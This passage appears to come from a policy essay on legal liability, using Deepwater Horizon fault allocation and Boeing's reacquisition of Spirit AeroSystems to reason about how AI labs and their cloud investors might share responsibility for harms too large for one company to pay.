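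More than four years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Judge Carl Barbier assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *BP grossly negligent in 2010 oil spill, judge says* reports that Barbier called BP's conduct "reckless" and the other two companies' conduct "negligent". BP's larger share therefore reflected worse conduct as well as its central role. JURIST's *Federal judge finds BP bears majority of responsibility for Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2014) reports that the finding of gross negligence exposed BP to penalties of up to $18 billion.

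The companies had spent those years accusing one another, which slowed the case but helped bring out evidence. BP accused Halliburton of destroying test results, and Halliburton later pleaded guilty to destroying computer simulations of its cement work. The public mainly blamed BP, although Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew. People in the laboratory experiments were lenient towards companies that acted through others, but BP was a household name and its managers had taken part in decisions on the rig.

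The companies did not pay in proportion to the judge's percentages. In its contracts, BP had promised to cover pollution claims against Transocean and Halliburton, and Barbier upheld those promises for compensation but not for penalties. BP spent more than $60 billion on the disaster, and the contractors settled for far less. An AI lab and a cloud company could likewise agree in advance which of them would compensate victims, whatever a court later decided about fault. Such a promise is worth little if the company making it lacks the money to keep it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser warned that the company responsible for the next large spill was unlikely to have BP's resources.

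Both disasters led to reform. The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls and created a $1 billion fund for cleaning up spills. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, the act also limited an offshore operator's liability to $75 million plus the full cost of the clean-up. BP chose not to rely on that limit after Deepwater Horizon, and Congress left it in the law. But the government broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling and issued new safety rules. In 2011 it also cited Transocean and Halliburton for safety violations. Until then it had cited only the companies that operated wells.

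We can't safely attribute these reforms to the number of companies involved, because the politics of 1990 and 2010 were so different. But regulators had evidently decided that they needed to supervise more than the well's operator. Companies that supply a dangerous project can still bear some responsibility for it even when one client is clearly in charge.

### Boeing and its fuselage supplier

Boeing split off part of its manufacturing and later took it back. In 2005 it sold its plant in Wichita, Kansas, to an investment firm, hoping to cut costs and concentrate on designing and assembling aircraft. The plant became the main part of a separate company, Spirit AeroSystems, which kept making 737 fuselages for Boeing. In 2023 Boeing found wrongly drilled holes and badly fitted parts in fuselages from Spirit.

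In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage to Boeing with damaged rivets. Workers at Boeing's factory opened the panel so that a Spirit team could repair the rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. Six months after the accident Boeing agreed to buy Spirit, and it completed the purchase in December 2025. Boeing said it wanted both workforces to have the same safety and quality systems, priorities and incentives. It also had a financial reason, since Spirit was losing money and Boeing had been advancing it cash to keep production going.

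Buying a supplier lets a manufacturer inspect the supplier's work and correct mistakes without arguing over a contract. But the bolts went missing in Boeing's own factory, and investigators criticised Boeing's training and oversight. Common ownership might have prevented the damaged rivets or made the repair easier to coordinate, but it would not have made Boeing's workers record that they had opened the panel. It is too early to tell whether the purchase has improved quality.

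Splitting off its fuselage plant as Spirit did not protect Boeing's reputation when the fuselages were faulty, and Boeing depended on Spirit too heavily to let it fail. A cloud company could be in a similar position with a struggling partner lab if most of its customers used that lab's model.

### When no company could pay

Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, is far larger than the small contractor in Brooks's example. It could easily pay the families of two patients who died in a hospital, so a merger with Amazon would give it no extra financial reason to prevent an accident of that size. A merger might give a start-up like Character.AI such a reason.

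A catastrophe would be different because the damages could exceed what any company can pay, and if nobody survived, nobody could sue. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed ten million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $100 trillion, far more than any company is worth. Investors would also sell the company's shares, so much of its value would disappear before it could pay anyone.

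Integration solves the judgment-proof problem only for disasters that cost more than the lab could pay but no more than the company that owns it could. Suppose a lab could pay $1.5 trillion and an integrated company $4 trillion. Both could pay in full for $1 trillion of harm. For $3 trillion, the lab could pay half and the integracted company all of it, so integration would greatly strengthen the incentive to take care. For $100 trillion, the lab could pay 1.5 per cent and the integrated company 4 per cent, so both would have far too little at stake.

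Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability usually makes dangerous companies too small but can make some of them too large. Oversized companies are most likely when there is a small chance of damage far beyond the company's value, and growth raises that chance faster than it raises production. They mention the risk of a disaster like the one in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. A company that used its own chips and cloud to deploy many more AI agents could fit this description if the agents became more dangerous in large groups.

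Shavell suggests making other companies pay if they have assets and can control the company that causes the harm. Amazon and Google have the assets, but they have only limited control because they have no votes at Anthropic. Hansmann and Kraakman would go further and make shareholders pay a company's unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings, whether or not they control it. Amazon and Google together owned 28 per cent of Anthropic after its public offering, so they would owe 28 per cent of whatever Anthropic couldn't pay. That would give them a strong reason to ask about safety tests before investing, though even they could not pay their share of $100 trillion.

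Governments could instead require AI developers to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out companies that should be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful if the insurer can't see their precautions. An insurer can check whether a tanker has a double hull much more easily than it can judge whether a lab has tested a model properly.

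Safety regulation and criminal penalties can work even when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. A regulator can require precautions before a model is released, and executives may fear prison. But as Shavell points out, regulation works only as well as the regulator can judge which precautions to require.
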